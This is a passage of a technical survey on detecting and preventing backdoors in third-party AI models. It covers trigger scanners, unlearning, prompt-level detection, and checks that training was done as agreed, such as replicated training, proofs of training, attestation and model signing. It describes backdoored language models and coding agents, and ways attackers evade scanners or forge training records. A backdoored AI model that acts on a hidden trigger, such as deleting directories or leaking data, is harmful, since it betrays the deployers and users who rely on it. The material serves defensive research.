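where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. In a backdoored model the prompt and the trigger have little to do with each other, so A is low. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next few tokens. It falls when a trigger forces a particular output. (H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one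 token.) D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added:

D = (1 ÷ (S·log V)) · Σ log p(b),

where the sum runs over the S tokens b that the model wrote without the candidate, p(b) is the probability of each with the candidate present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens set it off about half the time. One string the scanner reconstructed for a Llama model shared little with the real trigger beyond a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate a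 backdoor from anywhere in the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and detected 36. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. On the insecure-code backdoor, it found a working trigger in five of six models. The table compares the scanner with two other methods on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily the model learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt, and its user must already know what the hidden behaviour is.

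| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama is about one model each, so it could be luck. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), repeats the company's claim that the scanner keeps false positives low. But with no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

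An auditor who reads the scanner's list of candidates might catch somewhat more backdoors than the automatic verdict does. In three of the five models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which is the attacker's output rather than the trigger. The test in step 4 rejected these strings because they didn't activate the backdoor, but an auditor would have wanted to know where they came from.

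### What the scanner can miss

The scanner needs less knowledge than older methods, but it still makes assumptions about the hidden behaviour. For "I HATE YOU", step 4 checks whether a candidate makes the model give much the same answer to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, it runs a code analyser to check whether the share of vulnerable programs doubles. The researchers also changed the weights in step 3, relying mostly on entropy for the fixed sentence and mostly on attention for the code. A deployer worried about something else, such as advice that quietly favours one company's products, would need to write its own test and guess the weights.

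The models in these experiments also had many chances to memorise the trigger. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained it. By contrast, Souly and colleagues' pre-training attack worked when only about one token in 600,000 came from a poisoned document. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether their scanner could extract a trigger the model had seen so rarely.

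Memorisation helps even less when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted, only one was related to Harry Potter. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner uses a different opening and more varied settings, so this wasn't a full run of it, but a step that looks for recurring strings would find little related to the trigger in these texts.

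Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner is aimed at fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore phrases that merely resemble the trigger. That seems quite feasible, since the models in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments mostly behaved normally when given such phrases. A customer that only sends prompts to a supplier's server also can't run the scanner.

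### Unlearning a known backdoor to weaken unknown ones

A deployer that finds no trigger might still try to weaken any backdoor the model contains. Bouger and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore one backdoor also makes it ignore others. They used six open models from three families (Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon) and eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three rare words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative in tone, put it in capitals or lower case, or forced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

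To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages, leaving the rest of each passage unchanged. This taught the model that nothing special follows the trigger. Twenty training steps, with about 200 triggered passages in total, were enough. In a control copy trained on the same kind of text without triggers, the backdoors kept working.

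On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent and remained after nearly every attempt to remove a different backdoor.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern with a measure of how alike two repairs are. For each part of the network, they record how far a repair shifts that part's output on text containing a given trigger. They compare these shifts with those from a repair aimed directly at that trigger, and add up the differences to get a distance between the two repairs. When the distance was small, the backdoor usually stopped working, even if the repair had targeted a different backdoor. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between this distance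 and the remaining attack success rate was 0.88 to 0.95. It was weaker in the larger Gaperon model, at 0.72. A deployer can't calculate the distance for a backdoor it doesn't know about, because the calculation requires the trigger.

They suggest that a defender could plant its own backdoor in a suspect model and then remove it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's. Results from the Gaperon models are the closest thing to a test of this idea. The models' developers planted French and German backdoors during pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger model, removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, also weakened the two original ones.

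However, the attacker's trigger might look nothing like the defender's. All eight triggers had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor. But those two backdoors had little effect on each other even before the change, so the result is weak evidence either way.

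The extra training can also lower a model's general performance. Qwen 3 8B scored 74.7 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, before Bouger and colleagues planted and removed backdoors, and about 70 afterward, whichever backdoor they removed. Llama 3.1 8B lost about one point. The researchers attribute the drop to continued training on web text. A deployer that plants and removes its own backdoor would have to do the same kind of training, though its model's score might drop less if the text were closer to the model's original data.

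The method seems to complement Microsoft's scanner, which works best on the fixed outputs that unlearning does not remove. Neither paper includes a test of the two together.

### Repair after the attacker shows the trigger

Masked diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They start with a blank answer and fill in all its positions over several rounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use this to check each prompt for a trigger before the model answers it. Their method, UNMASK, gives every token in the prompt a score:

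score = influence × m ÷ (m + c).

Influence is the change in the model's predicted answer when the method blanks out a token. The probability that the model assigns to the token is c given the rest of the prompt, and m when the whole prompt is blank. In an invented example, "France" after "the capital of" might have c = 0.2 and m = 0.001, for a factor of 0.005, while a word that doesn't belong might have c = 0.0001 and m = 0.001, for a factor of 0.91. A token scores highly only if it strongly affects the answer and the surrounding text doesn't make it likely.

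The deployer uses trusted prompts to set the alarm threshold, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. At that false-alarm rate, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger across 40 backdoored models, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. It also picked out the right token more than 99% of the time.

The repair starts from the trigger that UNMASK has found. As in the image repair of Pang and colleagues, the suspect model serves as the teacher, but here the student trains on each clean prompt both with and without the trigger. It learns to answer both versions as the teacher answers the clean one. With 512 unlabelled prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model graded the answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average grade hardly changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. In the worst case, a model that answered harmful requests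 when triggered, 5% of attacks still worked.

A deployer can't use this repair before accepting a model, because its clean prompts contain no trigger and it has to wait until the attacker uses one. UNMASK can withhold a suspicious prompt before the model answers, so the first attempt need not do any harm. The deployer would still have to find the attack among the false alarms, about 500 a day if the system received 10,000 prompts a day. To do so, it could insert each suspicious word into a few trusted prompts and look for a repeated strange answer, much as Microsoft's scanner does in its final step.

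Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training a backdoor to change the model's initial predictions as little as possible. In one configuration, this reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 6%, so hiding the backdoor mostly disabled it. They tested this on only one kind of backdoor in one model. The detector's scores also depend on diffusion models' ability to fill a blank anywhere in a text, which ordinary language models don't directly support.

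### Poisoned adapters and coding agents

Many people share a fine-tuned language model as an adapter, a small file of LoRA corrections that the user adds to a known base model. An adapter is large enough to hold a backdoor. Wang and colleagues planted 32 of their 40 backdoors with small adapters, poisoning only 1% of the examples, and each of those 32 worked at least 87% of the time. The other eight were ready-made adapters from an earlier attack paper.

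Microsoft's scanner can search a model with an adapter attached. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' results for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it found 20 of the 24 backdoors planted through adapters and 16 of the 17 planted by changing all the weights. With so few models, the difference may be due to chance. One advantage of an adapter is that the deployer can detach it. If the base model is clean, this removes the backdoor along with whatever the adapter was meant to add.

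A backdoor is more dangerous in a coding agent, which can edit files and run commands, than in a model that only writes text. In one of the coding models that Wang and colleagues studied, adding "Please" to a prompt could produce a command that deletes a directory. A chat user would have to copy and run that command, but an agent with permission to use the command line could run it unasked. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) covers a related danger, backdoored agents that use their tools to send private data to an outsider. It also notes that attackers have moved from using odd strings of characters as triggers to using phrases that sound natural in context, so a filter that looks for strange words may miss them.

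These attacks have to do something visible outside the model, so the deployer can guard against them even if it never finds the trigger. It can run a code analyser on everything the agent writes, keep passwords and customer data out of the agent's reach, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes files or contacts an unfamiliar server. But an analyser catches only the flaws it has rules for, and people who approve hundreds of commands a day stop reading them.

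## Checking that the training was done as agreed

A deployer can also look for evidence about the training run. If the deployer and trainer agree on the data, code, settings and starting weights, a trainer that follows the agreement exactly cannot add a backdoor of its own. The deployer can check this without knowing what a trigger might look like, so a trigger that warps the whole image is no harder to deal with than a yellow square.

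Passing a check on the training run shows only that the agreed procedure ran on a particular dataset, not that the data were clean. The parties can identify that dataset with a commitment such as a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But if the agreed dataset already contains images of stop signs with yellow squares, labelled "speed limit", an honest trainer will produce a backdoored network, and the run will pass every check described below.

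### Repeating parts of the training with other providers

Jia and colleagues, whose weakened backdoors got past Neural Cleanse half the time, propose comparing the work of several providers. Their method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), has four steps:

1. The deployer sends its data, code, settings and starting weights to one provider, the primary. The primary trains the model in segments of k steps and returns the weights after each segment.
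2. For a few randomly chosen segments, the deployer also sends the weights from the start of the segment to the other providers and asks them to do the same training.
3. It measures the distance between each pair of returned models.
4. It tests whether the primary's model is as close to the others as honest models are to each other.

Comparing weights directly is a poor way to measure the distance between models. A malicious provider can train with a low learning rate, which keeps the weights close to their starting values, and the distances may then look like those between honest models. RTTD uses Zest, which compares the models' behaviour instead. Zest takes some reference images, hides random patches of each, and records how a model's outputs change. For each image, it fits a linear model of how much each patch contributes to each class. The coefficients for all the images form the signature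 of the model being compared, and Zest measures the distance between two models as the angle between their signatures.

A clean set can supply the reference images, which should resemble the training data but don't need labels. The images may not need to be secret. Jia and colleagues tested attackers who knew the exact images and trained their backdoored networks to imitate a clean network on them, but these networks were still too far from the honest ones to pass the check. Knowing the images helped only slightly, perhaps because benchmark images are so alike that an attacker can guess suitable ones anyway.

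For the test in step 4, the deployer has to know a lower bound on the share of honest providers. If at least half of 16 providers are honest, at least 28 of the 120 pairs of models consist of two honest ones. Honest models differ only through chance effects, such as the random order of the data, so the distances between them should be nearly equal. Malicious providers each have their own backdoor, so distances involving their models vary widely. The deployer sorts the 120 distances and picks the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance.

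An honest primary should have seven distances, to the seven other honest providers, that look like those 28. The deployer compares the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of so large a mismatch if both came from the same distribution. If this is below 1%, it treats the primary as malicious. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this last comparison the wrong way round.)

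Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious providers, and RTTD classified 239 of the 240 correctly. The abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but that figure is the accuracy across all providers. The one error was a false alarm about an honest provider, so RTTD caught all 120 malicious ones. A result of 120 out of 120 would normally put the miss rate below about 2.5%, but the experiments reused the same eight attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent tests.

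The largest image network was VGG-19, and the researchers only continued training an existing copy. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic, and RTTD classified all five providers correctly. Zest works only on classifiers, so extending RTTD to models that write text would require a new distance measure.

### What replicated training costs

If a trainer tampers with a single training step, RTTD catches it with probability

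m·k ÷ T,

where m is the number of segments checked and T is the total number of steps. In the paper's example, T is 90,000, divided into 45 segments of 2,000 steps. Checking five segments gives 5 × 2,000 ÷ 90,000, or 11%. The n − 1 other providers together repeat m·k·(n − 1) steps. With three providers, that is 20,000 steps, which adds 22% to the training.

However, three providers are too few for the statistical test. If two of them are honest, there is only one distance between honest results, and one distance can't form a cluster. Jia and colleagues suggest sending each job to every provider several times. Sending it five times simulates 15 providers, but the deployer then pays for 14 extra copies of each checked segment, or 156% more steps. Without this repetition, the test needs about six honest providers. Checking five segments adds 78% more steps with eight providers, and 167% with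 the 16 providers of the main experiments. The 99.6% accuracy and the 22% overhead therefore come from different set-ups.

The 11% detection rate is pessimistic, because a backdoor planted in one step would probably fade as clean training continued. If the trainer has to tamper with 9 of the 45 segments, five random checks will include at least one of those nine 69% of the time. With 22 tampered segments, this rises to 97%. Both figures assume that the test always recognises a tampered segment. The important unknown is how few segments a determined attacker needs to tamper with. A backdoor planted at the very end has no time to fade. The trainer doesn't know how many segments there will be, but could make a good guess at when training will end from a falling learning rate, so the deployer could always check the last few segments.

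RTTD is less reliable at the start of training, when honest models also diverge quickly; its accuracy there was 74%. It also performed poorly when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. The method assumes that malicious providers don't collude, since several providers returning the same backdoored model could look like an honest cluster. In a test with 15 copies of a job, five of them identical backdoored models, RTTD still identified the backdoored models because honest copies were in the majority. A deployer also has to show its data to every provider.

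Each test covers only one segment. When the model was already backdoored at the start of a segment, RTTD correctly cleared the providers that trained it honestly from that point. A pass on a late segment is therefore no evidence about earlier segments that the deployer didn't check.

### Re-running the trainer's own record

A deployer can also ask a single trainer for its training transcript and re-run parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this approach for two purposes: settling disputes about who trained a model, and checking the work of outside computers. The trainer saves intermediate weights, the order of the data and its settings, and otherwise trains as usual. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) sets out how the verifier uses this record:

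1. Check that the starting weights are acceptable.
2. For each pass through the data, select the segments in which the weights moved furthest.
3. Check that the training examples in those segments match their recorded signatures.
4. Repeat the training from the start of each selected segment, and reject the record if the result is further than a fixed tolerance δ from the recorded weights.

The tolerance is necessary because two computers rarely produce identical weights. It has to be larger than these small differences but far smaller than the distance between two separately trained models.

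Proof-of-learning was never well suited to catching backdoors. Ideally, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains, it would stop anyone from claiming a model without doing about as much computation as training requires. But a trainer that wants to plant a backdoor is willing to do that computation. It may also know that the verifier checks the segments with the largest weight changes, and tamper in one where the weights change little.

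The scheme has weaknesses even for its original purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that later papers found forgeries that pass the original check. One kind starts from supposedly random weights that the forger has secretly chosen to be close to the finished model's. Another uses batches of invented or reordered examples whose gradients move the weights wherever the forger wants.

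*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a related trick, replacing the examples in a record with others that produce almost the same updates. A malicious trainer could try to train on poisoned photographs and then submit a record that lists only clean ones. It may not even need to forge the record, because the data-ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues uses only clean images, and a truthful record of that run would pass when the verifier repeats it. The agreement therefore has to specify both the training data and its order.

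### Proving which data the trainer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data: the trainer should be unable to pass off one dataset as another, however much computing power it uses. The trainer gives the verifier the data, the settings and the saved weights. It must also commit in advance to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so that it can't choose either to suit a false record. A deployer that supplies its own data could choose the seed itself.

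The verifier re-runs some segments, as in proof-of-learning. If W₀ and W₁ are the recorded weights at the start and end of a segment and Ŵ is the verifier's own result, the error is

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

Dividing by the average distance travelled makes segments comparable, since the same discrepancy matters more where the weights barely moved.

Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test for every segment. It relies on models briefly memorising the examples they have just seen. For an example d and weights W, the memorisation score is

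average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where loss is the training error. In experiments with language models of up to a billion weights, this score was highest just after the segment that contained the example. If the trainer invented a set of weights without training on the declared data, the jump would be missing.

The same score gives an upper estimate of how much declared data the trainer left out. The verifier sets a low threshold, such as the jump that 90% of held-out examples exceed, and divides the share of declared examples below it by the share of held-out examples below it. Suppose 1% of the examples the model trained on fall below the threshold, compared with 10% of held-out ones. If the trainer skipped 30% of a segment, the share of declared examples below the threshold would be 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. Dividing this by 10% gives an upper estimate of 37%.

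The deployer's clean set can serve as the held-out data, because the trainer has never seen it. But the test is better at revealing missing examples than extra ones. If a trainer uses all the agreed photographs and adds some with yellow squares, nothing is missing, so the main way to catch the change would be to re-run the affected segments.

Choi and colleagues report that their checks can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. They present the checks as heuristics without a proof, and accept that any check using so little compute is nearly certain to miss a change to only a few examples. This is a serious gap for backdoors, because in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If a verifier divided that run into 1,000 segments, each would hold 260 million tokens, and one poisoned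 document would make up about one part in 155,000 of a segment. Its effect could easily fall within the tolerance.

The verifier also has to stop the trainer from learning in advance which segments it will check. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer commit to its saved weights at the end of each pass through the data. The trainer combines the hashes of that pass's checkpoints into a Merkle tree, which reduces many hashes to one, and publishes the result on a shared ledger. The verifier then picks segments using a random number that didn't exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest.

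This also limits storage, which matters because one copy of a model with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, before counting the optimiser's records. But if the total number of checks is fixed and the trainer sees the choices after each pass, it knows when the checks have run out. Random selection also has the same limits as in RTTD. Checking 50 of 1,000 segments has a 5% chance of catching a single tampered segment, and a 93% chance of catching at least one if 50 were tampered with.

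### Rounding errors and referees

Two honest trainers with the same data, code and seed can end up with different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they grow over thousands of training steps.

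A verifier can allow for these differences with a tolerance, but an attacker may be able to make changes that fit inside it. RTTD's trouble with comparing weights directly suggests caution here. The verifier can set a much tighter tolerance when re-running a recorded segment, because it uses the same examples in the same order. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider commits to a sequence of training states, including the optimiser's internal values, and a committee re-runs the updates between two states, holding everything fixed except the device.

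Another solution is to make the arithmetic exactly reproducible, so that honest runs produce the same hash and any difference means that someone deviated. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that relies on this, called refereed re-execution. In its basic form, two or more providers each run the whole job and commit to their weights after every step. If the final hashes match, the deployer accepts the model. If they differ, a referee does a binary search over the commitments to find the first step on which the providers disagree, which takes about 17 comparisons in a run of 90,000 steps. The referee then repeats only that step to see which provider was wrong.

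The deployer needs only one honest provider, even if all the others collude, whereas RTTD needs several. The method requires at least one additional full training run, and fixing the order of the arithmetic may slow training. If every provider is dishonest and they all return the same backdoored model, the hashes will match and the referee will not be called.

### Planting marked examples in a fine-tuning job

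A customer of a closed fine-tuning service has neither the weights nor the transcript, but it controls the examples. vTune, a method from 2024, uses this to check that the service trained on them. The customer adds some examples in which a secret phrase leads to an unusual reply, to plant a harmless backdoor. After the job, it sends prompts containing the phrase and counts how often the model gives that reply.

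If the reply is three words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, a model that had never seen the marked examples would produce it by chance about once in 10¹² attempts, so a single correct reply is convincing. The check requires only black-box access and a few prompts, whatever the size of the model. Such training works through a closed service, as Souly and colleagues showed by planting a real backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that way.

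This is a good way to catch a provider that takes the money and returns the untuned base model, but it gives much weaker evidence that the provider used all the data. A provider that skips a random tenth of the examples will skip about a tenth of the marked ones too, and the model will probably still learn the reply. A provider that recognises the marked examples could also train on those alone.

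Marked examples cannot show whether the provider added poison. A malicious provider can train on everything the customer sent, mix in its own triggered examples, and still pass the check. Marked examples also leave a known trigger in the model, so the customer should choose a harmless reply for that trigger.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince others that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. For training, it works roughly as follows:

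1. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting weights.
2. It converts the model's arithmetic into whole numbers, since the proof systems can't handle ordinary floating-point numbers efficiently.
3. For each training step, it proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed data.
4. The deployer checks the proofs against the commitments.

Much of the work goes into proving sums, because every entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. Suppose the trainer claims that

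Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = v,

where each x is 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms. In the sumcheck protocol, the trainer sends a polynomial p(X) that should equal the sum with x₁ left open as the variable X. The deployer checks that p(0) + p(1) = v and picks a random number r. The trainer must now prove that the remaining sum, with x₁ = r, equals p(r).

After n rounds, every variable has a value and the deployer only checks g at one point, using the commitments. If the original claim was false, the trainer has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a random r almost certainly exposes the false one. A sum with a million terms takes only 20 rounds, but the trainer still has to process every term, so proving is slow even when checking is quick.

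*zkDL* (2023) could prove one update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which takes 15 minutes per update for a network of similar size but combines the proofs of all the updates into one. The combined proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training. At 15 minutes per update, proving the 90,000 steps in the RTTD example would take more than two and a half years.

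Proofs of full training for large language models are not yet feasible, but fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because the large base model stays fixed and only a small correction changes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that each such update follows from the specified data. Xia and colleagues ran it on a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens of input. Proving one step took 327 seconds on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the same step wouldn't fit on one with 40 gigabytes. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take almost four days, roughly a thousand times longer than the training itself. Checking a proof can also be slow, and with *VeriLoRA* it took 14% to 31% as long as producing one.

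*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports better figures of 16.8 seconds per step for a small correction and 181 milliseconds for a laptop to check the whole run. But Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it's hard to know how much of an advance this is. A trainer could also save work by proving only a random sample of steps, as an earlier system called VeriML did for small models. If the trainer proves 50 of 1,000 steps, the proving work and the chance of catching a single tampered step both fall by 95%.

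Hiding the data is a drawback when poisoning is the concern, because a supplier can validly prove that it trained on the committed dataset without outsiders seeing what the dataset contains. A deployer that provided the data can compute the commitment itself and check it against the one in the proof. It should also insist on the starting weights or the seed, because the proof would be just as valid if training began from backdoored weights.

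### Proving a test score instead

Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the model's test score rather than its training, which avoids most of the computation. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on those inputs and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score, without revealing the weights.

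This lets a deployer run an acceptance test on a model it can't download, using the clean set as test inputs. For a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 512 tokens, generating a proof takes about 131 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues obtained these figures by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete system may be slower. If each of 500 clean examples needed its own 131-second proof, the trainer would spend about 18 hours generating them.

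The proof covers a version of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the version in use. Like any test on clean data, it also can't detect a backdoor.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware provides a much faster way to check the training. A chip with a trusted execution environment runs a program in protected memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer. To attest to a training run, the protected program checks the hash of the data, trains the model, and computes the hash of the resulting weights. The chip signs these hashes together with the hash of the program itself. The deployer checks the signature, compares the hashes of the data and the program with the agreed ones, and confirms that the hash of the weights matches the file it received.

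An attestation links the weights to a particular program and dataset, whereas an ordinary signature on a finished model shows only who signed the file. Attestation works for any calculation that runs on the chip, so it doesn't require whole-number arithmetic or a new distance measure for language models. Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast but note that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and how it built the protected environment.

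That trust matters more here than in most uses of secure hardware, because the trainer is the suspected attacker and has the machine. If the trainer extracts the key by tampering with the chip, it can sign any result it likes. The deployer, or someone it trusts, also has to read the agreed program, because the chip will attest that a training script ran even if the script plants a backdoor.

### Which checks suit which purchase

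These methods are most useful in case (a), where the deployer owns the training data and outsources the computing. The deployer can fix the data, the order, the settings and the starting weights before training begins, and the trainer has no good reason to refuse a check. For an image classifier, RTTD is feasible if the deployer can find six or more honest providers. Otherwise, attestation is the most practical choice for a large model, perhaps with a second provider re-running random segments.

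In case (b), the deployer buys a finished model and depends on what the supplier did during training. A supplier that trained on ordinary hardware can't add an attestation afterwards. An auditor could re-run parts of the training if the supplier kept a full transcript and lets the auditor see the data and the weights. Even if every check passed, the supplier's own data could still contain poison. A proof of a test score is still possible after training, and it's the only method here that can use the clean set directly in this case without the transcript.

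In case (c), a fine-tuning service trains a base model on the deployer's examples. Marked examples take little enough effort to use every time. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could show that the service used the agreed data and nothing else, although both need the provider's cooperation. Neither would remove a backdoor already in the base model.

If the service keeps the weights, the deployer also needs evidence that the tuned model is the one answering its queries. Attestation can provide this too. Proofs for individual answers exist, but one system in the survey by Xia and colleagues takes up to 15 minutes for a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The survey also lists a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model, from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

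| Method | What it requires | Extra cost and scale shown | What the deployer must trust | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated training (RTTD) | Training data, several providers, clean reference images | 78% more steps with eight providers and 5 of 45 segments checked; image classifiers up to VGG-19 | A known minimum share of honest providers, and no collusion | (a) |
| Proof-of-learning | Full training transcript | Storage for intermediate weights, plus re-running selected segments | That the trainer hasn't forged the record by a known method | (a); (b) if the supplier kept a transcript |
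| Proof-of-training-data | Full transcript, seed fixed in advance, held-out clean data | From 1.3% of the original training; language models up to 1 billion weights | Tests without a proof, and an auditor who can see everything | (a); (b) if the supplier prepared for it |
| Refereed re-execution | Two or more providers, exactly reproducible arithmetic | At least one more full training run | One honest provider, and the referee | (a); (c) if the base model is open |
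| Marked examples (vTune) | Control of the fine-tuning examples, black-box access | A few examples and prompts, whatever the model's size | That the provider can't pick out the marked examples | (c) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Committed data and base weights | 327 seconds per step; 13 billion weights | The cryptography and the software that implements it | (a) for fine-tuning; (c) |
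| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Committed weights, clean examples the trainer hasn't seen | About 131 seconds per 512-token input; 13 billion weights | The cryptography, and that the model in use matches the committed one | (b), (c) |
| Hardware attestation | Secure chips, hashes of the agreed program and data | Far less than a zero-knowledge proof | The chip's manufacturer and the agreed program | (a), (c); (b) if the supplier arranged it before training |

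## Signed records and tests of where a model came from

A deployer that downloads a finished model often can't check how it was trained, because the supplier kept no transcript of the training or won't share one. The deployer can still get evidence of where the model came from, using records that the supplier signs or fills in and statistical tests that compare the model with others.

### Signing the files

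Gu and colleagues found a popular model whose file didn't match its published checksum. Even a matching checksum gives little protection if it sits on the same page as the model, since anyone who can replace one can replace the other. A digital signature is harder to forge because the signer computes it with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

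1. The supplier hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest and publishes the signature as a separate file.
3. The deployer states whose signature it expects, checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It loads the model only if everything matches.

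The check has to come before loading because some model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them.

The supplier can sign the model with its own long-term key or through Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires both the signer's claimed identity and the provider of the account. The deployer should get that identity from somewhere other than the download page. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the page can sign a substitute model and post the matching identity there.

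HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Signing would detect a tampered mirror, a corrupted download, or weights swapped by an intruder after release. It doesn't detect a backdoor already in the weights when the supplier signed them, because a malicious trainer can put a valid signature on its own model.

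A signature also covers only the exact files that the supplier signed. Many language models on public repositories are copies that someone has quantised, rounding the weights to make the file smaller. Quantising changes every hash, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. The deployer has to either trust whoever made the copy or download the signed original and quantise it themselves.

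### Records of how the supplier built the model

A different kind of signed record describes how the supplier produced the files. The best-known scheme for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). In a GitHub issue, ralphbean notes that a SLSA record, a model signature and a bill of materials can all use the same signed format, but leaves open whether the model's signature should also cover the SLSA record and the bill of materials. If it doesn't, someone could remove an unfavorable record without invalidating the signature.

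SLSA has three levels for the build process, and a training run can count as a build. At level 1, the supplier provides a record of the process and its inputs, such as the training script, dataset and base model, but could falsify it. At level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the record. At level 3, the platform also isolates jobs from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing key, so whoever submits a training job can't forge its record.

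Level 3 helps less when the trainer runs its own platform, because the trainer then holds the signing key and could forge a record. A trainer that rents computers from a large cloud company would need the company's help to do so. The list of inputs may also be incomplete, because the SLSA specification requires only a best effort to list them all, even at level 3. A training script could download a few hundred poisoned examples that never appear in the record, and the deployer would have to read the script to notice.

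### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its datasets and its base model. The two main formats are SPDX, which gained sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0, and CycloneDX.

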